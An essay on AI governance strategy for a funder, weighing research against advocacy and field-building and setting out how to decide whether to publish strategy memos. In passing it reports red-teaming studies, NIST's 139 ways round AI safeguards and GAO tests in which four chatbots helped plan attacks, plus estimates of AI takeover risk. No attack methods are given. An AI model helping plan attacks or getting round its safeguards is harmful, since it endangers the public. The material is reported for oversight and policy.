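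Muehlhauser's solution was for longtermists to invest in people, by building their own skills and credibility and by recruiting and training others. He thought anyone who wanted to do strategy research should first study widely, talk to veterans of the field and work in a government or a leading AI company. Alternatively, they could take on a narrow question from someone who had done these things. When a reader suggested that the research was merely neglected, he maintained that it was hard, noting that people had done a fair amount of it in private without convincing many others.

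This advice is fairly safe, because someone who knows how a ministry works will be useful under most strategies. Following it is slow, though, and it leaves open when to stop preparing.

More recent evidence suggests the shortage of people has become more specific. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported a lack of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, which makes organisations extremely selective and keeps promising candidates out. Automation is making this worse by raising the standard for new recruits. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of documents on hiring, also found strong pipelines for young technical researchers but a shortage of mentors. Its author thought the route into policy and governance was less robust. According to *A complete overview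 of our AI safety talent pipelines*, some skilled candidates give up and find work in other fields because nobody matches them to a role.

If this is right, a fellowship for beginners could just lengthen the queue for jobs. The foundation might do better by paying a few experienced officials to supervise fellows for a year, or by covering the fellows' salaries at a regulator that can't afford to hire them. One of the six recommendations from the MATS interviews was to place people directly in policy work.

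### What research leaves behind

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe asked what research contributes. He described a two-stage process in which research produces assets and a decision-maker, such as a chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state, later uses them. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, competent advisers, and the authority and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

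Under what Dafoe called the product model, research is valuable mainly because it produces written answers to specific questions. This suits work such as developing a vaccine, where everyone can see in advance what a useful result would look like. Dafoe thought that researchers help keep the model popular because promising a concrete result makes it easier to win a grant. Under the field-building model, which he preferred, most of the value comes from how research changes the people who do it and the field around them. Research brings in expertise from other subjects, makes researchers more competent, gives them prestige, and creates jobs in which institutes can test and train junior staff.

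The two models lead to different grants. Suppose a retired diplomat and a 26-year-old fellow would write equally good reports on how to verify an agreement. A funder who follows the product model should be indifferent between them if they cost the same. One who follows the field-building model should usually choose the fellow, who has 40 years left to use what they learn from the project. But the diplomat might be the better choice if the report must carry authority this year.

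Dafoe's estimate that "perhaps ~80%" of the value lies outside the written product is a guess, and he gave no calculation for it. He also directed an institute that trained researchers, which gave him some reason to think highly of training. He gave the written product a larger share for technical AI safety, though still less than half.

Even if the figure was right on average, it wouldn't show that a funder should move its next dollar from research to training. Dafoe himself thought the best way to build the field might still be to aim for good research. Governments fund basic science similarly: they choose projects on their merits but justify the spending partly by the trained people and new businesses it produces. A fellowship that taught networking but not research would probably not give its fellows much authority.

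He also expected the product model to become more appropriate as particular problems became clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution, such as a constitution for a new institution. This has happened in parts of AI governance since 2020. For example, a legislature that wants to fix its definition of an incident needs a text before the vote.

Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their consequences helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that avoiding an arms race would take global control, well before anyone had built a bomb. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have planned for, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, and the personalities involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical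 brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the world needed experts on many subjects who could adapt to events and had trusted access to the people in power.

The nuclear example partly supports this. A plan from 1913 would have been useless in 1946, and it clearly mattered who took part in the decisions. Groves helped convince American leaders, wrongly, that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time, and few people could correct him because he controlled the information about the world's nuclear supplies.

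But other parts of the story fit Dafoe's model less well. Wells influenced Szilard through something he wrote, which fits the product model, with an effect that took several decades. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was a written answer to a specific question. Oppenheimer knew what he knew because he had built the bomb, and nobody had trained him in advance to govern it, so the case doesn't show that early field-building would have produced people like him. Most importantly, the attempt failed. Some of the world's best experts wrote a serious plan, and the United States and the Soviet Union still didn't agree. A funder can't determine from one case whether the right share is 80% or 40%, and this one suggests that expertise may not have been the main thing missing.

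### Political will

Segerie (2026) argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the field already knows enough to act. He runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank that does most of its work out of public view, and he tells readers to discount his argument because organisations like his would get more money if people accepted it.

Segerie begins with well-known measures that aren't in use. SaferAI, which rates companies on how they manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every good practice in the industry would score 59%. The US government's AI action plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap precaution against engineered pandemics, but screening still isn't compulsory. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that around 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the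 risk from misaligned AI, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will take.

Segerie thinks that officials don't insist on such measures because most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 policymakers with the most influence, and he sorts them by how far they have come:

- Level 0: they know that serious people see a big problem
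- Level 1: they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk
- Level 2: they actively push for safety
- Level 3: they push for it even at some cost to themselves

He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums haven't reached level 0. In the US Congress, 40 members have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, and he counts about three at level 3. He reports that the first group has doubled roughly every 5.5 months since it was "a handful" in early 2023. But growing from a handful to 40 in about three and a half years is closer to one doubling a year, so the faster rate can only describe a shorter period.

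Segerie also searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader objected that many submissions discussed the idea in other words, and used a language model to find concerns about loss of control or something similar in 108 of them (7%). Segerie then checked the submissions his own tool had flagged and found about nine that discussed extinction or human disempowerment. His claim that under 1% explicitly mention existential risk still holds, but far more submissions show awareness of the broader danger than use the word "takeover". The people who write to a UN consultation also aren't the officials he wants to persuade.

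To show how much political will could achieve, he cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it does now and 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement to slow AI development. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%, which lowers the estimated reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. These figures are one person's judgements. Much of the benefit comes from giving technical researchers time to apply their work, so it depends on there being research worth applying.

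Segerie wants more advocates and more repetition of their message. He cites a well-known study in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that one meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and that officials have to hear the same message from several independent people. He concludes that funders should stop treating overlap between advocacy groups as waste. That seems reasonable, though a sceptic could use the same figure to argue that persuasion is a poor use of money. The finding may also not apply to ministers' advisers, who can be easier to convince than voters, because the subject is their job, or harder.

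He gives a more encouraging example from Canada, where one person working for the advocacy organization ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed a public statement. This led to hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Signatures and hearings are still some distance from passing a law, and further from making the world safer.

Independent sources support the view that politics is a constraint. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how the AI safety community arrived in Paris expecting governments to respect the international process begun at the Bletchley summit. The US and the UK refused to sign the final statement, and the author admits underestimating how quickly political priorities had moved. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* puts raising political interest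 first among the things safety advocates should do.

The most serious objection is that advocacy can backfire. Dean Ball, who favours light regulation, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules. Segerie replies that if the chance of a takeover is around 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. This argument works for someone who accepts the 50% but is much less persuasive at 2%, and even at 50% it doesn't help anyone choose between a law that would reduce the risk and one that would increase it. Ball also reports that many policymakers have heard of artificial general intelligence and chosen to dismiss it, so hearing about it again from the same sort of people may only annoy them. Segerie accepts that the messenger matters, and thinks this is a reason to fund advocates who are independent of American AI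 companies.

### Having a proposal ready

Officials who want to act need proposals they can enact. European legislators were willing to require incident reporting, but more advocacy wouldn't have fixed the gap in their definition. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, makes this argument more generally. It compared the technical tools assumed in policy documents from the US, the EU and China with what researchers could do, and concluded that targeted research was urgently needed before the proposals could work. Some of those gaps have probably closed since then, but regulators have also become more ambitious.

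Chatham House, a think tank in London, expects that a durable international system for AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Political interest after a crisis may last only months. An international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years to develop, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If Chatham House and ITU are right, people have to do most of the drafting while hardly anyone in government is interested. *AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, is an example of such work. It identifies 20 policy options that performed well across five scenarios and assesses how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each would be.

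Segerie doesn't deny this. When a reader brought up Milton Friedman's view that ideas matter mostly once a shift has come, Segerie answered that governments in a crisis choose plans that already have champions, from sources they already trust. Ash Carter's 1991 briefing fits both views, since he brought the senators a finished analysis and then helped draft the law. Segerie still wants some kinds of research, such as studies of what persuades officials, demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI models, and work that turns general principles into requirements for companies.

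The disagreement is mostly about where the next dollar should go, and the answer probably differs from one policy to another. DNA screening has been well understood for years and seems to lack only political support, while incident reporting has had political support in Europe but lacks a good text. An international agreement may lack both. Segerie thinks basic verification methods are good enough to start with, whereas Barnett and Scher list many unanswered questions about chips. The balance can also change quickly. Segerie published his essay by July 2026, about two months before the agreement to pace the frontier, and somebody now has to work out what "pace" means and how a company would show that it was complying.

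A funder can apply this to each proposal by asking what the group would do if a sympathetic minister called tomorrow. A group that could send a draft bill by the end of the week probably needs advocates, while one that would have to spend a year working out what to ask for needs researchers.

### How the field divides its people

The funding estimates for 2025 and 2026 don't separate research from advocacy, so staff numbers are the better guide. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time, or the equivalent, on technical AI safety, and 500 on everything else, including governance and advocacy. His corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. His list for the second group, added up by category, looks like this:

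| Category | Organisations | Staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting, whistleblower support and monitoring companies | 3 | 26 | 5% |

The total of 489 is slightly below McAleese's headline figure. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on AI safety. Readers pointed out both overcounting and undercounting. One who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, while another noted that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list. The fivefold growth since 2022 is also doubtful. McAleese's trend of about 30% growth a year would imply roughly 230 people in 2022 rather than 100, so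 he probably counted more widely the second time.

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe (2025) estimated that the United States had 202.5 governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people mainly by job title, using public websites and LinkedIn. He left out government employees and the ten staff of the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group he ran, which had failed to get money from most of the field's large donors. Including those ten would reduce the ratio to about 3.1. He still put the ratio at nearly three to one after accounting for researchers' own advocacy, using assumptions he considered generous.

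Segerie would like between one and three advocates per researcher. With the same 258 people, one per researcher would require about 73 American researchers to become advocates, and three would require about 138. He adds that only about a fifth of the field's roughly 500 non-technical staff are "knocking on doors rather than researching", which seems to apply the American ratio to the whole world. McAleese's table gives a similar share for advocacy groups, but many of the remaining people aren't researchers either. For example, it lists 50 staff at the European AI Office, whose job includes enforcing the AI Act.

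Green-Lowe wants more advocates because, he argues, governance research changes companies' behaviour only by making advocates more effective. On this view, each researcher's value depends on how many advocates use the work, and a small team of advocates can't use the work of a large team of researchers. This is a good argument against writing papers that nobody will take to a legislature, but a weaker one for a particular ratio, because many people can use the same proposal. Advocates in 50 states can use the same model law, and so can regulators and company lawyers, who appear in neither of his totals.

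The advocates face much larger opposition. Corporate Europe Observatory, cited by Segerie, counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on the EU's digital laws in 2025, although many of them work on subjects other than AI. It also found that industry had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023. Ten more researchers would do little about that, and ten more advocates might not do much either unless they could offer officials something industry couldn't.

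### How field-building fixes priorities in advance

Funding the fellowship would not let the foundation avoid these disputes. The fellows could decide for themselves which problems matter, with better information than anyone has today, but whoever runs a fellowship chooses the fellows and the reading list, and both affect what the fellows will later want to work on.

There is some evidence that field-building programmes strongly influence what the field works on. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The survey reached people who had stayed in the field, so it can't show how many others these projects put off. Respondents may also misremember what changed their minds. Still, if even half of those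 answers are accurate, a few programmes have done a lot to shape the field's work.

Selection can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants to a fellowship are evenly split on whether to aim for a worldwide halt to advanced AI. The selectors favour a halt and unintentionally accept 10% of the applicants who agree with them and 5% of those who don't. Two thirds of the fellows will then favour a halt. If the course persuades a fifth of the others, the share rises to 73%. When a funder later surveys the field's experts, many of whom came through the fellowship, it will find what looks like a strong consensus, although the applicants were evenly divided. The effect would be just as strong if the selectors opposed a halt.

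The bias may be more about types of work than opinions. Most entry programmes in AI safety prepare people for research. Segerie complains that funders and evaluators with a research background reward new arguments, although repeating an old one is often what moves policy. Someone who would negotiate very well with a ministry may do badly on an application that asks for a writing sample. Dafoe's model has a similar weakness, because one of the assets it includes is prestige for people with "thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks". Somebody has to judge whose perspectives are thoughtful, and that person's priorities will carry more weight for years.

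Reading lists also preserve old priorities. Students can learn a lot from the Rethink Priorities survey as history, but a student who treats it as a to-do list may start a career based on the priorities of 2022 and reach a senior post in the 2030s.

Field-builders can count some of their results. ML4Good has run more than 20 training camps in ten countries, and its founder, Segerie, reports that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, some at the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. That is an impressive share, though some of them would have entered the field anyway. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that many people whom research and policy organisations are about to hire would do more good by starting organisations that bring in and train others. She works at Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of this training,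 so the people who fund, evaluate and advocate field-building are to some extent the same.

One commenter on her essay, who expected AI to match the best human experts at AI research in 2028, thought programmes for complete beginners were already becoming less worthwhile. Another replied that very little of people's impact in AI safety comes through their research, and that capable newcomers can become useful quickly with help from AI models. If the first commenter is right, the foundation should look for mid-career people who already know how a government works and only need to learn about AI. That would also weaken the effect of selection and teaching, since a former trade negotiator is less likely than a recent graduate to adopt the organisers' priorities wholesale.

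If the foundation funds the fellowship, it could ask for a few safeguards. At least one selector could be someone from outside the field, such as a retired civil servant, who scores applicants without knowing their views on AI risk. The reading list could include the best arguments against the organisers' own strategy. Fellows could spend most of their time on skills that any strategy would need, such as drafting legislation or inspecting a data centre. The organisers could also publish the share of each year's fellows who agreed with them at the start and at the end, so that a funder reading a later survey would know how much of the agreement came from the fellowship.

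## Deciding whether to publish strategy work

The foundation's staff and grantees will write memos about whichever proposals it funds, and somebody has to decide who may read each one. Some people want to keep such work private to protect the public, while others want to save the author time or protect an employer's image. Even a good reason often applies to only a few pages of a memo.

### Information that could do harm

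In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when it may cause harm or help someone to cause harm. He distinguished many kinds, of which four seem most relevant to strategy work:

- Data hazards come from specific details. A memo on chip monitoring might explain how to make a monitor report that a busy chip is idle.
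- Idea hazards come from a general idea, even without details. A reader might never have thought of slowing a rival's AI project by attacking its power supply.
- Attention hazards come from pointing out which known facts matter. An argument that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others uses familiar premises, but it could persuade a minister to join a race.
- Enemy hazards come from making an opponent stronger. If a memo names the two legislators who are wavering on the reporting law, the law's opponents will know whom to call.

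Attention hazards are particularly awkward for strategists, whose job is to work out what matters. They can make a memo hazardous even when every fact in it is public. The Pentagon used similar reasoning in July 2026, when it restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons tests to people with a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon feared that adversaries would use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

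This decision also shows how easily people can apply the argument from hazard too broadly. Many of the reports had been public for years, so a serious adversary had plenty of time to copy them. They often described shortcomings in expensive weapons, which gives the department another reason to want fewer people to read them. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that hiding malfunctions could cost service members their lives. People who could fix a weakness also need to know about it, and anyone arguing from hazard has to count what they lose.

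There is hardly any direct evidence on how often published strategy work has done harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. An author who believes publishing would be hazardous should at least be able to say who would misuse the information, what they would do with it, and why they couldn't do it already. If not, the worry is probably too vague to justify withholding anything.

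### Frank discussion of drafts

In 2019 a researcher wrote on a public forum that private Google Docs about AI safety often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical public post, including comments from people who almost never wrote in public. Others explained that some people didn't want to go on record with an off-the-cuff thought, especially if they represented an organisation. One said that polishing a comment for strangers took three to five times as long. Several found that people commenting on a private draft were trying to help the author, while public critics were often trying to win. Authors could also choose their critics and make embarrassing mistakes in private. People also liked being able to attach a comment to a particular line, and other features unrelated to privacy.

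One participant defended private drafts as a division of labour, in which small groups improve early work and authors publish what they are prepared to vouch for. This is a good case for keeping drafts private, but it gives authors no reason to withhold the finished version.

The researcher who started the discussion worried about what gets left out of published work. Authors leave out comments that they disagree with or have no room for, and commenters rarely post them elsewhere. Some authors take years to publish, or never do. The researcher had read a couple of important unpublished drafts, but only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation. Private documents make some people franker, but they made this researcher more guarded. Commenting on them was more stressful because a foolish remark might mean no more invitations, and at least one other participant had felt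 the same.

Authors can prevent part of the loss by asking commenters at the start whether their remarks may be published later, with or without their names. Chen's summit questions appeared with their comments attached. People probably write a little more carefully when they know their comments might be published, but for most drafts that seems acceptable.

### The cost of writing up

A lot of work stays private because nobody finishes it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives several examples from technical safety research. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years in most other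 fields. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for staying out of academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy.

These are much stronger reasons to avoid conferences than to publish nothing. A strategist can post a rough memo in an afternoon, with a warning at the top about which parts are least reliable.

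Making a memo clear to strangers takes extra time, and it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose it would take 30 hours. If two other groups are each about to spend 50 hours on the same question, and the memo would save each of them half that time, then those 30 hours save 50. If nobody else is interested, the author should probably start on the next memo. However, the author often can't tell which case applies, because the other groups don't publish what they are working on either. Authors also can't reliably judge whether everyone who needs a memo already has it, because they can only count the people they know.

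### Reputation

Some authors fear that readers will remember a mistake for years. In the 2019 discussion, one participant worried that strangers would take a speculative remark about AI as a confident prediction, and another mentioned outsiders who publish harsh criticism of casual comments. An organisation has more to lose. If a think tank publishes a memo that merely considers a worldwide AI moratorium, a ministry may stop returning its calls.

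But readers can trust published work partly because its authors risk their reputations. If authors publish only their safest claims, their reputations will be better than their judgement deserves. The "no longer endorsed" label on the 2017 argument for putting research before policy helps readers treat it as a record of what one well-placed person got wrong. They would have learned nothing from it if the author had kept it private.

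Reputational damage therefore seems the weakest of these reasons for withholding work when only the author would suffer. It is a stronger reason when publishing would harm other people, for example if a careless memo made officials suspicious of everyone who works on AI safety. Even then, the author can often solve the problem by rewriting the memo or labelling it a working paper.

### Trust with officials

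Secrecy is most common in advice to governments. Segerie wrote in 2026 that 70% of the work of CeSIA, his think tank, consists of private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. He guessed that perhaps 90% of the policy work done inside administrations is largely invisible too.

Segerie favors working this way because so few people make the decisions. In France, he argues, the executive matters more for AI policy than parliament does, and perhaps three or four people within it are important, all of whom know one another. An advocate who arrives with urgent talking points may damage the relationship at the first meeting. Segerie prefers to find out what an official is working on that month, send a short note about it, and introduce the official to useful people. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's real concerns, and by then will trust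 the person answering.

The notes often identify measures that officials can support without political risk because another official document already uses the same wording. This advice would be much less useful if the officials' opponents could read it. Unpublished notes sometimes have public results. CeSIA worked on the questions for the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, and Segerie says CeSIA made sure they covered whistleblower protection and thresholds for unreasonable risk.

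A commenter who works closely with French AI safety groups objected that invisible work has "no correction loop", because nobody criticises a bad memo and its author's reputation doesn't suffer. Since so few officials matter, one organisation's poor advice could also make them unwilling to listen to other organisations, which might never learn why. The commenter added that trusted advisers have an incentive to avoid unwelcome subjects. Segerie accepts that an adviser who never explains the real risks can become a sycophant, and that access to the executive may disappear on election day. The commenter wanted insiders to be open about their reasoning, but wasn't asking for less insider work.

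Groups that advise officials privately should probably publish their analysis, and most of the time they can. An official needs an adviser to keep quiet about what the official asked, said and was unsure of, but the analysis itself is usually less sensitive. A group can publish its view of how a law should define an AI incident without revealing which minister's adviser wanted to know. Ash Carter's group published its findings soon after briefing the senators in 1991. Tactical advice is different, since a note on how to win over a particular minister can hardly be public while the minister is still deciding.

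### Clearance by an employer

A strategist who works for an AI company usually needs its permission to publish. Companies have legitimate reasons to review work first, such as protecting trade secrets and security details. Some former staff complain that reviewers also consider whether the company will like the conclusions.

Transformer quotes an unnamed former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was correct. He said this affected which projects people started, since few want to spend months on something they may not be allowed to release. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for talking about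 its downsides.

Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also pays for much of the nonprofit research that competes with AI companies for staff and attention, so readers might discount the article a little. But most of the article criticises the nonprofit world, including Coefficient Giving's place in it.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and then advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence, explained his departure in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024. He wrote that people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that were important to him. He considered some constraints reasonable, and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but they had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, to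 work on issues across the whole industry, and to be more credible when he told governments to hurry. He couldn't say which reason was the most important. His departure is good evidence that the constraints were a burden on a senior policy researcher, but it doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed any particular finding.

In December 2025 WIRED alleged that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives both sides. At least two members of the economic research team had left, and one, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company's chief economist reports to its head of global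 affairs, who is known for damage control. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, adds that an outside economist who had worked with OpenAI also thought it was increasingly publishing work that flattered its products. All three articles rely on WIRED, so they count as one source.

OpenAI denied the allegation. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he thought OpenAI, as the leading company putting AI into the world, was expected to take responsibility for the results and should "build solutions" as well as publish research.

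This is partly right, since a company that predicted mass unemployment and did nothing about it would deserve criticism. That is a reason to publish the finding with a plan, but it doesn't justify withholding the finding until the company has one, because a government may be better placed to make the plan.

In 2026 OpenAI launched the *Economic Research Exchange*, a programme that supports outside economists who study AI's effects. OpenAI selects projects partly by how well they fit its own priorities. The programme could still be an improvement if the economists can publish unfavourable results without OpenAI's approval.

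### Clearance by a government

Public agencies withhold studies too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent two days trying to get round the safeguards of several AI systems, and found 139 new ways to do it. They also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to be useful. NIST never published the completed report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays WIRED's reporting, says that according to people familiar with the matter, NIST withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so the evidence for the motive comes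 from anonymous sources.

Concern about hazards could have justified withholding the 139 methods, but it hardly justified withholding the criticism of the framework, which would have helped anyone trying to use it. The following July, the administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of testing. Some of the findings eventually came out in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which discusses the design and results of an exercise at the same conference but describes the agency behind it only as an undisclosed government partner. Readers got this account about a year late and without the agency's authority.

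A larger case involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government and used to publish its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that in June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing them while they implemented an executive order. The testing continued, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre, by then renamed, was still not publishing its research.

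The best reason for the halt is that some recent models can carry out cyberattacks, and an attacker could use a detailed assessment to decide which model to use and for what. But a security agency can nearly always find some risk in releasing information, and it is rarely blamed for withholding it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions should be explained in public. His argument is especially strong for the rules themselves. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Those documents seem unlikely to help an attacker unless they describe the tests in detail.

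### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people hold the same information, and any of them can release it. If each acts on their own judgement, the person who thinks release is least harmful decides for the whole group. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five people have independently found a reliable way to fool chip monitors, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each is careful and well-meaning, but has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be good. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the method becomes public 67% of the time. With 20 such people, it becomes public about 99% of the time. The risk grows with the number of people because any one of them can publish by mistake, and the others can't undo it.

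In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep quiet about evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and that April German physicists alerted their government to the possibility. Silence might have gained only a few months, since other laboratories were close to the same result.

The usual remedy is for the people who hold the information to decide together. If the five in the example publish only when at least three agree, the chance of a harmful release falls from 67% to about 6%. Someone who doesn't know who else has the information can still ask why nobody has published it. If the idea is fairly easy to have, others have probably had it and decided not to publish.

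The curse also works in reverse. Suppose a memo is harmless and useful, and any of five reviewers at a company can block it. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly seeing a problem, the memo gets through only 33% of the time, because the most worried reviewer decides for everyone. A majority vote would let it through 94% of the time. Brundage's complaint about review from many angles fits this pattern, and adding another careful reviewer would make the problem worse.

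These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. Five colleagues who trained at the same institute will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens both the curse and the protection a vote gives against it. A group can also have a shared interest in silence. For example, someone who has found evidence that their own field's favourite policy is harmful shouldn't let the policy's supporters outvote them.

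### Between full release and secrecy

Most of these problems have partial solutions, which protect different things.

| Option | What outsiders get | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Conclusions and the main reasons | Confidential conversations, unfinished working | Readers can't check the steps |
| Redaction | The argument with some details removed | Data hazards | The missing details may be the ones in dispute |
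| Delay | Everything, but later | Negotiations, votes, unrepaired flaws | It may come too late or never end |
| Access on request | Everything, for approved readers | Work that needs expert critics | People without connections may not ask |
| Outside review | An independent reader's public verdict | Evidence that can't be released | Its value depends on who chose the reviewer |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, redacted a report on a subject more dangerous than most strategy work. In spring 2026, its staff secretly tested whether four popular chatbots would help someone plan an attack, and all four did. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November without the prompts or the methods for bypassing the safeguards. The report named the chatbots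 but didn't say which had produced which plan. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), a GAO official cited safety as the reason for leaving out the prompts and specific recipes. GAO discussed its prompts with at least one of the companies, so people who could repair the safeguards could learn more than the public did.

The redactions make it hard for readers, who can't see the prompts, to judge how much the chatbots contributed to the plans. GAO's investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked where particular details had come from. But GAO published the companies' responses, and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots. This is a large improvement on NIST's silence, and it suggests that NIST could have released most of its own study safely.

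Another approach is to publish by default and put the exceptions in a separate document. In August 2026, five senators asked the administration how it decides to restrict access to AI models and requested an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Whoever writes that answer has to decide, item by item, what belongs in the annex. A think tank could do the same with a public memo and a short private appendix.

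Delaying publication works best with a fixed end date. CAISI's halt was supposed to last while officials implemented an order, but it was still in place five months later. An author who writes "private until the committee votes, or until 1 June at the latest" is much less likely to let a temporary restriction become permanent by accident.

Rethink Priorities put the summary of its 2022 survey in a restricted folder and gave readers access on request. When a reader asked why the findings weren't in the public post, another pointed out that the reasons were in a section of the document itself. A team member then said they had approved every request, generally within 24 hours. They had since opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because they now saw the risks and benefits differently, and partly because they had apparently reached the limit on how many people could share a folder.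 Rethink Priorities kept its policy on how readers should share the information.

The team approved everyone who applied, but the application step may still have made readers take the sharing policy more seriously, and it probably put off some people who didn't think they were important enough to ask. The team was right to reconsider, and to its credit, it publicly gave an unflattering practical reason along with the principled one. But in March 2026 the version of the announcement on Rethink Priorities' own website still told readers to request access. An organisation that restricts a document should keep a list of the places where it has described the restriction.

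### Deciding about one memo

Suppose the foundation has paid an analyst for a 20-page memo on whether to fund the chip-monitoring prototype. The analyst spends twelve pages arguing that engineers should build and test a monitor before diplomats draft an agreement, and three describing two ways to fool the current design. Another three pages cover private conversations with officials in two governments about which inspections they might accept. The last two give the analyst's reasons for doubting that one applicant's team could do the work.

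The foundation could decide what to publish in six steps:

1. Separate the parts that raise different problems.
2. For each part, name who could do harm with it, how, and whether they could do it already.
3. Name who would make a better decision or do better work if they could read it.
4. Find out who else has the same information, and decide with them.
5. Choose the least restrictive option that deals with the harm.
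6. Record the reason and a date for looking at the decision again.

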